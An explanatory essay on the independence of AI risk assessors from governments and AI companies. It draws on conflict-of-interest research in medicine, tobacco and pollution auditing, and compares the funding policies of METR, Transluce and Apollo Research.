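# Can scientific experts on AI risk stay independent of governments and companies?

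## Who assesses AI risk and what independence means

Assessors of AI risk are people and organisations outside AI companies who judge how dangerous AI systems are and how well their developers control the danger. Some sit on panels that write international scientific reports, some test particular companies' models, and some work in government institutes. Ministers, journalists and the public rely on their findings because few others can check claims about how unreleased models behave. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

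Such evaluators are hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most capable models hold shares in the frontier AI companies that develop them. Experts who neither hold shares in these companies nor work for them still need their cooperation. Earlier research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Governments have set up official panels and institutes, but governments have their own interests and disagree about what "safety" covers. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasts the rights-based approaches of Canada, the US, the UK and the EU with China's approach, which defines AI risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty,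 social stability and national security.

### Three kinds of assessor

International report panels read the published research and state what it supports, usually without running tests. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its writers jointly had full discretion over the content. The founding rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), support this by giving the chair the final decision on scope, on the choice of writers and on wording. They also let advisers nominated by governments record a dissent. The UK government, which sponsored the report, claimed that neither industry nor government had any influence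 over the content of the first full edition, in 2025. The rule about wording is better evidence than this assurance. However, nine of the fourteen members of the 2026 secretariat came from a UK government institute, the Crown owns the text, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers. The UN AI Panel, forty experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, is a newer body of the same kind.

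Third-party evaluators produce their own evidence by testing a company's models or examining its safety practices, and the company does not own them. METR, an American nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part, and no outsider could have done this work from published papers. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Some other evaluators are commercial. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

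Government institutes do similar technical work. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It aims to give officials an understanding of advanced AI that does not depend on what companies choose to tell them. It has public funding and direct access to ministers, neither of which a nonprofit can count on, but it also answers to a minister.

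These three kinds of assessor overlap a good deal. The AI Security Institute supplied most of the secretariat for Bengio's report and helps fund METR. A member of Apollo Research, another evaluator, helped write the report. Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel. When a panel, a nonprofit and an institute agree about a risk, how far their judgments are independent depends on how much staff, money and evidence they share.

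### Ties, bias, appearances and capture

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where payments from drug and device makers forced the profession to think the matter through. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For an assessor of AI, the primary interest is an accurate finding. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues, and most of these are legitimate in themselves.

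On this definition, a conflict of interest is a tie that an expert has, whether or not she gives way to it. An evaluator who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing has a conflict of interest before she starts her report, and she still has one if the report turns out to be correct. Experts often respond that they would never let money sway them, but the committee answers that nobody has accused them of being swayed.

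A judgement is biased if a secondary interest changed it. A tie may or may not produce bias, and the committee treats bias as a different kind of offence, which may amount to malpractice or scientific misconduct and needs other procedures. Bias is difficult to prove because outsiders can rarely establish what moved an expert, and many professional decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on either side. Conflict-of-interest policies therefore regulate the tie without waiting for proof of bias.

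The committee offers a way to grade ties by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm it could cause. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the expert has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks the work. The committee observed that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, but AI evaluation has few of them. Anka Reuel, who studies the subject at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get noisier when they test a system of many agents instead of a single model. Evaluators must therefore use their own discretion on many questions the field has not settled, and few outsiders have the access to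 repeat their work. Under those conditions, a modest tie matters more than it would in a routine laboratory test.

The appearance of bias is a separate matter because it depends on what other people believe. The National Academies committee disliked rules that contrast "perceived" conflicts with "actual" ones. Such rules imply that a tie is harmless until the expert gives in to it, and they let poorly informed critics or hostile reporters cast suspicion on proper conduct. Yet the committee also held that any conflict-of-interest policy has two purposes, protecting the integrity of judgement and maintaining public confidence. These positions are compatible if the test is what a reasonable person would suspect after learning the relevant facts. A government that must defend a decision in public can make little use of a valid finding if such a person has good reason to distrust it.

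Capture, a term from the study of regulators, means that an institution as a whole has come to serve the parties it should be judging. This can happen through the choice of topics, hiring or shared habits of thought, even if no member takes a bribe or lies. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the UN AI Panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions and for publishing no declarations of its members' interests, but adds that none of this is evidence of capture. That is correct, because missing declarations leave readers unable to tell what ties exist but do not show that anyone has taken control of the panel.

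Much of the public argument about AI experts moves from claims of a tie to claims of bias and then of capture, though each needs different evidence. A contract or a share register can prove a tie. Proving bias requires comparing findings, ideally those of experts with and without the tie who looked at the same question. Proving capture requires a pattern across an institution's work over several years, and most bodies that assess AI are too new to have one.

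Money gets most of the attention because, in the view of the National Academies committee, financial interests are easier than others to measure and so to regulate fairly. The committee did not think them more corrupting. On AI, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly argues that disclosure (publishing the tie while the expert takes part) and recusal (withdrawing the expert from the decisions it affects) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. For example, an expert who has argued for ten years that AI will be catastrophic, or that it will not, has a stake in the answer that a register of payments would not show.

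### Independence from companies and from governments

An assessor is independent of industry if the companies it assesses cannot use payment, access, jobs or contracts to change what it finds or publishes. It is independent of governments if states cannot do the same through appointments, budgets, control of wording or dismissal. An assessor can have one kind of independence without the other. Tucker and colleagues call them the two faces of independence and fault the UN AI Panel for addressing neither.

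The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and no company owns it. In February 2025 the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, changed its name from AI Safety Institute and announced a "renewed focus", but said that its work would not change. In a release reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised that the institute would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy. This is an awkward aim for a body that must also say when the technology is dangerous. The AI Now Institute, a research group, took the Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). None of this suggests that a minister altered a test result, but a minister who can reset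 an institute's focus has a say in which tests it runs.

Accenture is the reverse case. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would provide embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working within Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. No government set up the arrangement or chose the people. But Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and according to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. METR falls between the two cases, since it refuses company money but accepts some from the AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

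The most studied case of dependence on governments comes from climate science. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an organisation of governments, in 1988. The IPCC does no research itself (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors and assess the published literature, and thousands of other experts review their drafts. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, governments agree on the scope of each report, elect the scientific leaders, nominate authors and approve the summaries. They approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read, line by line in consultation with the authors, but accept the long underlying chapters as a whole (IPCC, 2024). When the US government announced in January 2026 that it would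 withdraw, the IPCC replied that participation was voluntary and open to every UN member, that it had 195 member states and that it would continue to decide by consensus.

### Credibility and influence

Assessors are more credible when they are independent of both companies and governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that evaluators should be free from commercial and political influence because their reputations depend almost entirely on the integrity of their assessments. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that companies pay for evaluations but have no say in who conducts them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to have pooled or ring-fenced funding and a firewall between its scientists and the UN office that houses its secretariat.

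Keeping assessors at a distance from companies reduces the knowledge available to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls a blanket ban on evaluators with past connections to a developer impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the relevant expertise. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who worked in the nuclear field before turning to AI evaluation for the British government, similarly told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Some evaluators accept closer ties on principle. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, and takes larger, long-established industries as its model.

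Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes the findings irrelevant to the people who write policy. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited link to the new panel, for administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. The richer countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should keep its distance from large technology companies, but four of its forty members hold their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

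The IPCC is the standard example used to argue for involving governments in scientific assessments. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes governments' endorsement as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success, because approving the summaries makes them active participants and gives them a sense of owning the contents. Governments also find it harder to dismiss text they have agreed to. Excluding them does not stop them from using the results as they please. Chatham House warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame "independent" expertise to suit their own agendas.

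The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed dividing the work between two reports on AI, one produced through the UN and a faster, more technical one on the risks of advanced systems, produced under another host. It argued that a single organisation attempting both would put the second report's speed, focus and independence at risk. It found no ideal host for the second report. The network of national AI safety institutes faced an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council's main advantage was that it brought fewer geopolitical complications.

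Another response is to separate the access evaluators need from the ties that compromise them. Evaluators need a company's models, documents and staff, but they can work without giving the company editorial control, the power to decide what their report concludes and whether anyone may read it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes placing evaluators close to the work while they keep full editorial control, avoid significant commercial ties and refuse any payment that depends on the result. This reduces the trade-off between credibility and expertise, but a company that grants access voluntarily can grant less next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this. No such law existed when he spoke. The EU's AI Act recommends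 that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not require it.

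## What industry payment does to expert findings

Bias is hard to prove in one expert, but researchers can detect it across many studies by comparing results according to who paid. Medical researchers have done this since the 1990s, mostly with drug trials, because trial reports usually include the funder's name and the trials address similar questions with similar methods. Research on tobacco adds evidence about experts who review other people's work, and an experiment in India tested the effect of changing how pollution auditors are paid. For AI, the main evidence is a count of academics who have taken company money.

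### Drug trials and their sponsors

The largest synthesis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's reviewers collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways, and pooled the comparisons where they could. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

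Each risk ratio in the table is the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Feature of the study | Papers pooled | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
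| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked well, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would too. The effect is moderate, and most company-funded studies would have reached the same result under another funder, so a reader who dismissed them all would lose a lot of sound evidence. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

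The row on harms matters most for AI, because an assessor of AI risk mainly reports on harm. It also has the weakest evidence. Cochrane describes the two groups' harm results as similar, but it pooled only four papers and rated their evidence as very low in quality. The interval is wide enough to include a large bias for or against sponsors.

Studies of food and drink show the same pattern as the efficacy results. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had funded the work than when there was no industry funding. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 intervention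 studies did.

### Reviews of passive smoking

The nearest medical parallel to an international AI panel's report is the review article, which sums up existing research, rather than the drug trial, which produces new data. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews, published between 1980 and 1995, of whether passive smoking harms health. It recorded what each review concluded and whether its authors had links to the tobacco industry.

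| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for affiliated authors and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the rest, which gives an odds ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero report an odds ratio of 88.4, from a regression that also accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Of these factors, only affiliation predicted the conclusion.

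Odds ratios are easy to misread. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item in BMJ, reported that authors affiliated with the industry were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless. Of the affiliated authors, 94 per cent did so, against 13 per cent of the others, which makes them seven times as likely. The 88 is an odds ratio, and it is so much larger because nearly all the affiliated authors reached the same conclusion. It is also imprecise, because only two affiliated articles found passive smoking harmful. If two more had done so, the odds ratio calculated from the raw counts would have dropped from 94 to 44. Even so, no plausible change in the conclusions of a few articles would remove the gap between the two groups.

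The table cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies looked for academics who already agreed with them, so some of the 29 might have written the same thing without being paid. This matters less to someone trying to learn from the literature, because either way affiliated authors supplied about three quarters of the reassuring reviews. Without them, the share of reviews finding no harm falls from 37 to 13 per cent. According to the BMJ, three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not tell which reviews to leave out.

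### How money acts without fraud

A funder can influence findings without anyone inventing data, and its earliest opportunity is the choice of question. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a comparison of the tobacco and technology industries, describes the Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette companies set up to fund outside scientists. The council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. They preferred to fund research on other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. A scientist could do honest and competent work on such a grant and still help the companies, because the grants filled the literature with answers to questions that did not threaten them.

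The food industry shows a similar pattern. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects that food companies sponsored. Of these projects, 40 per cent were about lack of physical activity and 10 per cent were about eating highly processed food.

A sponsor can also choose a comparison that its product is likely to win. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another product of the same company, or with the same drug at a different dose. Trials against a rival's drug are more useful to doctors, but the sponsor can still choose a favourable comparison. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that industry funding was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a favourable finding. Of 57 industry-funded trials designed to show that one treatment was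 equivalent to another, or no worse by more than a set margin, 55 succeeded. This is easier to show than superiority, and a company that chooses the margin and the rival drug carefully will rarely fail.

Sponsors have similar freedom in choosing which outcome to measure. A company can measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks, or end a trial before a slow harm appears. Sismondo writes that in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, Merck used most of the available design choices, including doses, patients, duration and definitions, to improve one result or another.

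Selective publication can distort the evidence after a study is over. Companies must submit their antidepressant trials to drug regulators, so researchers can compare the full set with what appeared in journals. Sismondo reports that trials with positive results were much more likely to be published, and that companies often published them several times by splitting or combining the data. Doctors who read only the journals therefore got an inflated picture of how well the drugs worked. Cochrane found no difference between company and other studies in selective reporting of outcomes, but that comparison covers published studies and misses trials that never appeared.

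Industry funding can also affect how studies word their conclusions, and Cochrane's own figures are the best evidence of this. Conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others, with a risk ratio of 0.83. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that company-funded animal experiments on statins, the standard drugs for lowering cholesterol, measured smaller benefits than other experiments did. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies drew favourable conclusions, against 21 of 28 of the others. The numbers are small, but one possible explanation is that companies want accurate measurements when deciding whether to pay for human trials, and also want other people to read an encouraging summary.

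The last route is unconscious bias. People tend to return favours and to come to see problems as the people around them do, often without noticing. Abdalla and Abdalla rely on this explanation for AI, arguing that repeated friendly contact with companies makes academics more likely to adopt the companies' view of what ethics requires. There is some evidence for it in medicine. Sismondo cites research linking industry payments to doctors with what they prescribe, and financial conflicts on guideline committees with recommendations that favour the companies involved. But none of the comparisons of trials or reviews isolates unconscious bias, because they record only who paid and what was found, and several of the other routes would produce the same pattern.

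Sismondo thinks the usual focus on academics with conflicts of interest misses the main cause of bias in drug trials. Between 70 and 75 per cent of what drug companies spend on trials goes to commercial contractors, and much less goes to independent researchers. The companies and their contractors usually design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article, even when professors are listed as authors. Sismondo therefore attributes much of the measured bias to companies acting directly in their own interests.

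Cochrane's medical ratios combine cases in which a company pays an outsider and leaves her alone with cases in which it controls the work and calls it sponsorship. They therefore do not show how much bias would remain if a company paid an AI evaluator but had no editorial control. It could be most of the 27 per cent or much less.

### Whether topic or quality explains the gap

Defenders of sponsored research often object that company studies differ from other studies in ways unrelated to bias. Companies may work on more promising drugs, or run larger and better trials that detect real benefits more reliably. If so, anyone comparing studies by funder would mistake differences in topic and quality for the effect of money.

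The extra favourable results in company trials do not come from sloppier methods of the kind that standard checks detect. Cochrane compared the two groups on the usual signs of a weak trial: how researchers generated the random sequence, whether they concealed the next allocation, how many patients they lost and whether they reported outcomes selectively. It found no difference on any of these, and company trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane infers an industry bias that the checks miss. Better trials could equally be detecting more real benefits, although that would not explain why the conclusions of company trials match their results less often.

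Differences in topic are harder to rule out, because a drug that a company chooses to test may really be better. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) partly addresses this problem. It examined 192 randomised trials that compared a statin with another drug, 95 of them with disclosed company funding. Because rival companies make the competing drugs, the study could test whether the winner depended on which company paid. When the maker of the drug under test funded the trial, the odds of a result in that drug's favour were about 20 times higher (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 93), and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher (7.1 to 168). These figures adjust for other features of the trials, including sample size and blinding.

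Across all 192 trials, however, Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between industry-funded studies and the rest. That would be expected if rival sponsors push results in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel out. A simple comparison of industry and independent studies can therefore miss a large effect. Many trials did not reveal who paid, but the researchers calculated that the gap between rival sponsors' results would vanish only if almost all the undisclosed sponsors had funded trials with results against their own interests.

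The strongest contrary evidence concerns the same drugs. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, combined statin trials in a network meta-analysis, which links many comparisons to estimate the effect of each drug and dose. The fall in LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) differed between industry-sponsored and other trials by an average of only 1.77 mg/dL, with an interval from −11.12 to 7.66. They concluded that real differences between statins at various doses explained the gaps that earlier studies had attributed to sponsorship.

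Both studies can be right, since they measured different things. Naci and colleagues asked whether sponsored trials exaggerate how far a given dose lowers cholesterol, while Bero and colleagues recorded which drug came out ahead. A company that tests a strong dose of its own statin against a weak dose of a rival's can measure both accurately and still mislead readers about which drug is better. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 such trials, nearly all of which compared non-equivalent doses. For statins, then, the more likely problem is the choice of comparison, which checking the measurements alone would not reveal.

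Neither analysis rules out the possibility that companies pay for trials they have good reason to expect will favor them. Statistical adjustment cannot rule it out either, because the analyst doesn't know what the sponsor knew when it decided to pay. A better test is to change how experts are paid and see whether their findings change.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a study of environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to get an audit every year from a certified private auditor. Each plant chose its auditor, agreed on the fee and paid it, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

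Working with the state's pollution regulator, the four economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. The control group kept the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set above what plants usually paid.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
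- In the second year they also tied part of the auditors' pay to how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Those who worked in both groups in the same period reported more truthfully for the treatment plants, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

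Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts. Accurate reports were useful because the regulator read them and had the power to punish plants.

This experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of drug trials, because plants were chosen at random for the new system. But it tested several changes together. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pool both took away the plant's power to reward a friendly auditor. Back-checks raised the risk of being caught, and the higher fee covered the cost of real measurements. Any one of these changes could have produced most of the effect. Separating them would have required more groups, such as one in which plants still paid their auditors but other staff repeated the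 readings. The result supports the whole package more strongly than it supports pooled funding alone, which some reformers propose for AI.

The auditors' work was also easier to check than that of AI evaluators. A second team could return to the same chimney with the same instrument and find out whether the first team had reported its reading honestly. When experts disagree about what an AI test measures, a second evaluation may show only that the two evaluators made different choices.

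### Industry money in academic AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla examined how many academics have financial ties to large technology companies. They listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at four leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto) and searched their websites and CVs. They counted a tie if a person had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 companies, held a studentship or postdoctoral post that one of them funded, or worked for one, even as an intern or consultant. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

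Many people could not be classified because they had published too little about their funding. The percentages that Abdalla and Abdalla give first exclude them.

| Faculty group | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Ties as share of known cases | Ties as share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

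The figure of 97 per cent has travelled without its denominator. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, for example, writes that 88 per cent of faculty in AI and 97 per cent in ethics had received funding from or worked for large technology companies, and does not mention that these are shares of those whose ties were known. For the ethics group the true share lies somewhere between 65 per cent, if none of the 16 unclassified people had a tie, and 98 per cent, if all of them did. (The breakdown by university for AI faculty also contains an error, since its rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat those for the ethics group, but the totals are consistent.)

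Even the lower figure is high, but many of the ties it includes are minor. A professor who did one summer internship as a student counts the same as one whose laboratory runs on company grants. If only direct grants and awards are counted, 19 of the 49 faculty in the ethics group had received company money, which is 39 per cent of the group and 58 per cent of those whose funding is known. Abdalla and Abdalla do not suggest that a studentship consciously biases a professor ten years later, and they warn that four elite departments do not represent all academics. One of them discloses that he had interned at Google and got part of his funding from an institute that receives about a third of its money from industry.

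They also found ties in the places where academics set the agenda. Of 17 opinion or perspective articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a financial link to the companies. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a present or recent affiliation with the companies. The exception was a workshop on financial services in which four heads of AI at large banks took part.

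The count of ethics papers ends in April 2020, before Anthropic existed and before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a large business. Much of the research it covers concerned fairness and bias in algorithms. It therefore provides little direct evidence about the people who now assess whether AI systems could help build weapons or escape human control.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a neighbouring field. It found that about half of the studies in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Research with industry ties was also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. That fits the first route described above, the choice of question. It does not establish that researchers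 with ties gave different answers when they asked the same question, or that the ties caused the difference in topics.

None of this work shows that funding has changed a finding about AI risk. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded who had ties but did not compare the conclusions of people with and without them. They could hardly have done so for their ethics group, in which only one person was known to have no tie. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, but those scientists were Google employees. Outside researchers learned how the tobacco industry had used its grants only after years of litigation forced it to release internal papers. No court case had produced a comparable archive for technology companies when Abdalla and Abdalla wrote.

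A proper test would also have to define a favourable finding. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective. An AI company may want its model to look safe, but it may also gain from a report that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous. Hiscott raises the possibility, which she calls cynical, that industry leaders stress the risks to present themselves as the only people who can manage them. If that is right, company money could push some experts towards alarm and others towards reassurance, and an average across all of them might show no effect, much as the effects of rival sponsors cancelled out in the statin trials. Researchers would have to compare assessments of the same model by evaluators with different funders, and work out in advance which answer each company would prefer.

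## Refusing company money, and the ties that remain

An evaluator can avoid the problems of sponsored research by refusing money from the companies it assesses, but then someone else has to pay its staff. Three third-party evaluators of frontier AI handle this differently. METR refuses company money and also donations from people who work at frontier AI companies. Transluce, an American nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, accepts such donations and publishes what share of its income they make up, while Apollo Research asks the companies to pay.

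### Three funding policies

Donations provide almost all of METR's funding. METR says it refuses company money because independent funding has let it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its results accurate. The first reason matters because, in medicine, sponsors often influence research through the choice of question. METR's ban covers gifts from employees of frontier companies and gifts made "at the direction of" those employees, so an engineer at OpenAI could not get around it by asking a charitable fund to send the money for her.

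METR's rule used to be looser. In a fundraising post from about 2025, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was not immune to conflicting incentives.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows money from AI companies and their employees, including payment for evaluations. It rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. In 2025, 32 per cent of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. The companies themselves paid nothing, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by the date of the policy.

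The policy relies on disclosing these donations to readers and does not claim that they are harmless. The disclosure is partly meant to comply with AEF-1, the field's own standard, which requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. With each evaluation of a particular system, Transluce says whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or employees of any of these companies. Including competitors is sensible because a donor who works at Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI as much as a favorable one on Anthropic.

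The published percentages don't show how many people donated. If forty engineers gave the 32 per cent, none of them would have much influence over Transluce, but if one or two rich early employees gave it, Transluce could worry about losing them. The percentages also exclude former employees, because the policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. An engineer who leaves Anthropic in March and donates in April is not counted, even if she still owns all her shares. The published percentage could therefore fall as donors leave the companies, even if the same people support Transluce and own the same shares.

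Apollo Research, which wants evaluation to resemble established industries, generally asks its clients to pay fair market value. It presents this as an interim arrangement until the field reaches an "ideal state" in which other mechanisms may be promising. Apollo also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This distinction is reasonable because a fee pays for a defined piece of work, while an evaluator may see an extra grant as a favour she ought to return.

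Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome of its work, but a company that dislikes a report can still choose another evaluator next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), imagined an auditor wondering, after publishing an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. A ban on outcome-based fees would not have prevented this. A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company would help more, but Apollo's published norms do not contain one.

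| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fees for evaluations | Takes none | Allows them, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Generally asks for fair market value |
| Donations from company employees | Refuses | Accepts; 38% of 2025 revenue | Published norms do not mention them |
| Free use of models | Accepts | May accept, and discloses it in the research concerned | Published norms do not mention it |
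| Staff with a financial interest in the company | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone with a significant interest | Recuses them |

Of the three policies, METR's protects best against pressure from paying clients, and Apollo's protects least. Transluce has no paying clients yet, but more than a third of its 2025 income came from people whose employers it might evaluate.

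### Growing on donations

METR has so far had little trouble raising money. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces figures from METR's 2024 tax filing. METR received $13.6 million in contributions, which made up 99.7 per cent of its revenue, and nothing in fees for services. It spent $8.2 million that year and kept the rest.

In October 2024 METR also announced a gift through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund ambitious projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it was to receive about $17 million of the $38 million raised for joint work with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities.

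In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over the previous six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in METR's 2024 tax filing, but that figure covers contributions recorded in a single year, while donors may pay commitments over several. The Audacious gift alone was larger than everything METR recorded in 2024, which suggests that much of the gift was recorded in later years. METR's funding has still grown, and $71 million would cover more than eight years of spending at the 2024 rate.

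METR does not intend to spend at the 2024 rate, and its largest cost is staff. Barnes wrote that METR competes with frontier AI companies for researchers, and that the pay at those companies limited its recruitment. None of the staff named in the 2024 filing received more than $275,000, including benefits and pay from related organisations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits donors with helping it hire researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. By CNBC's count, it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October.

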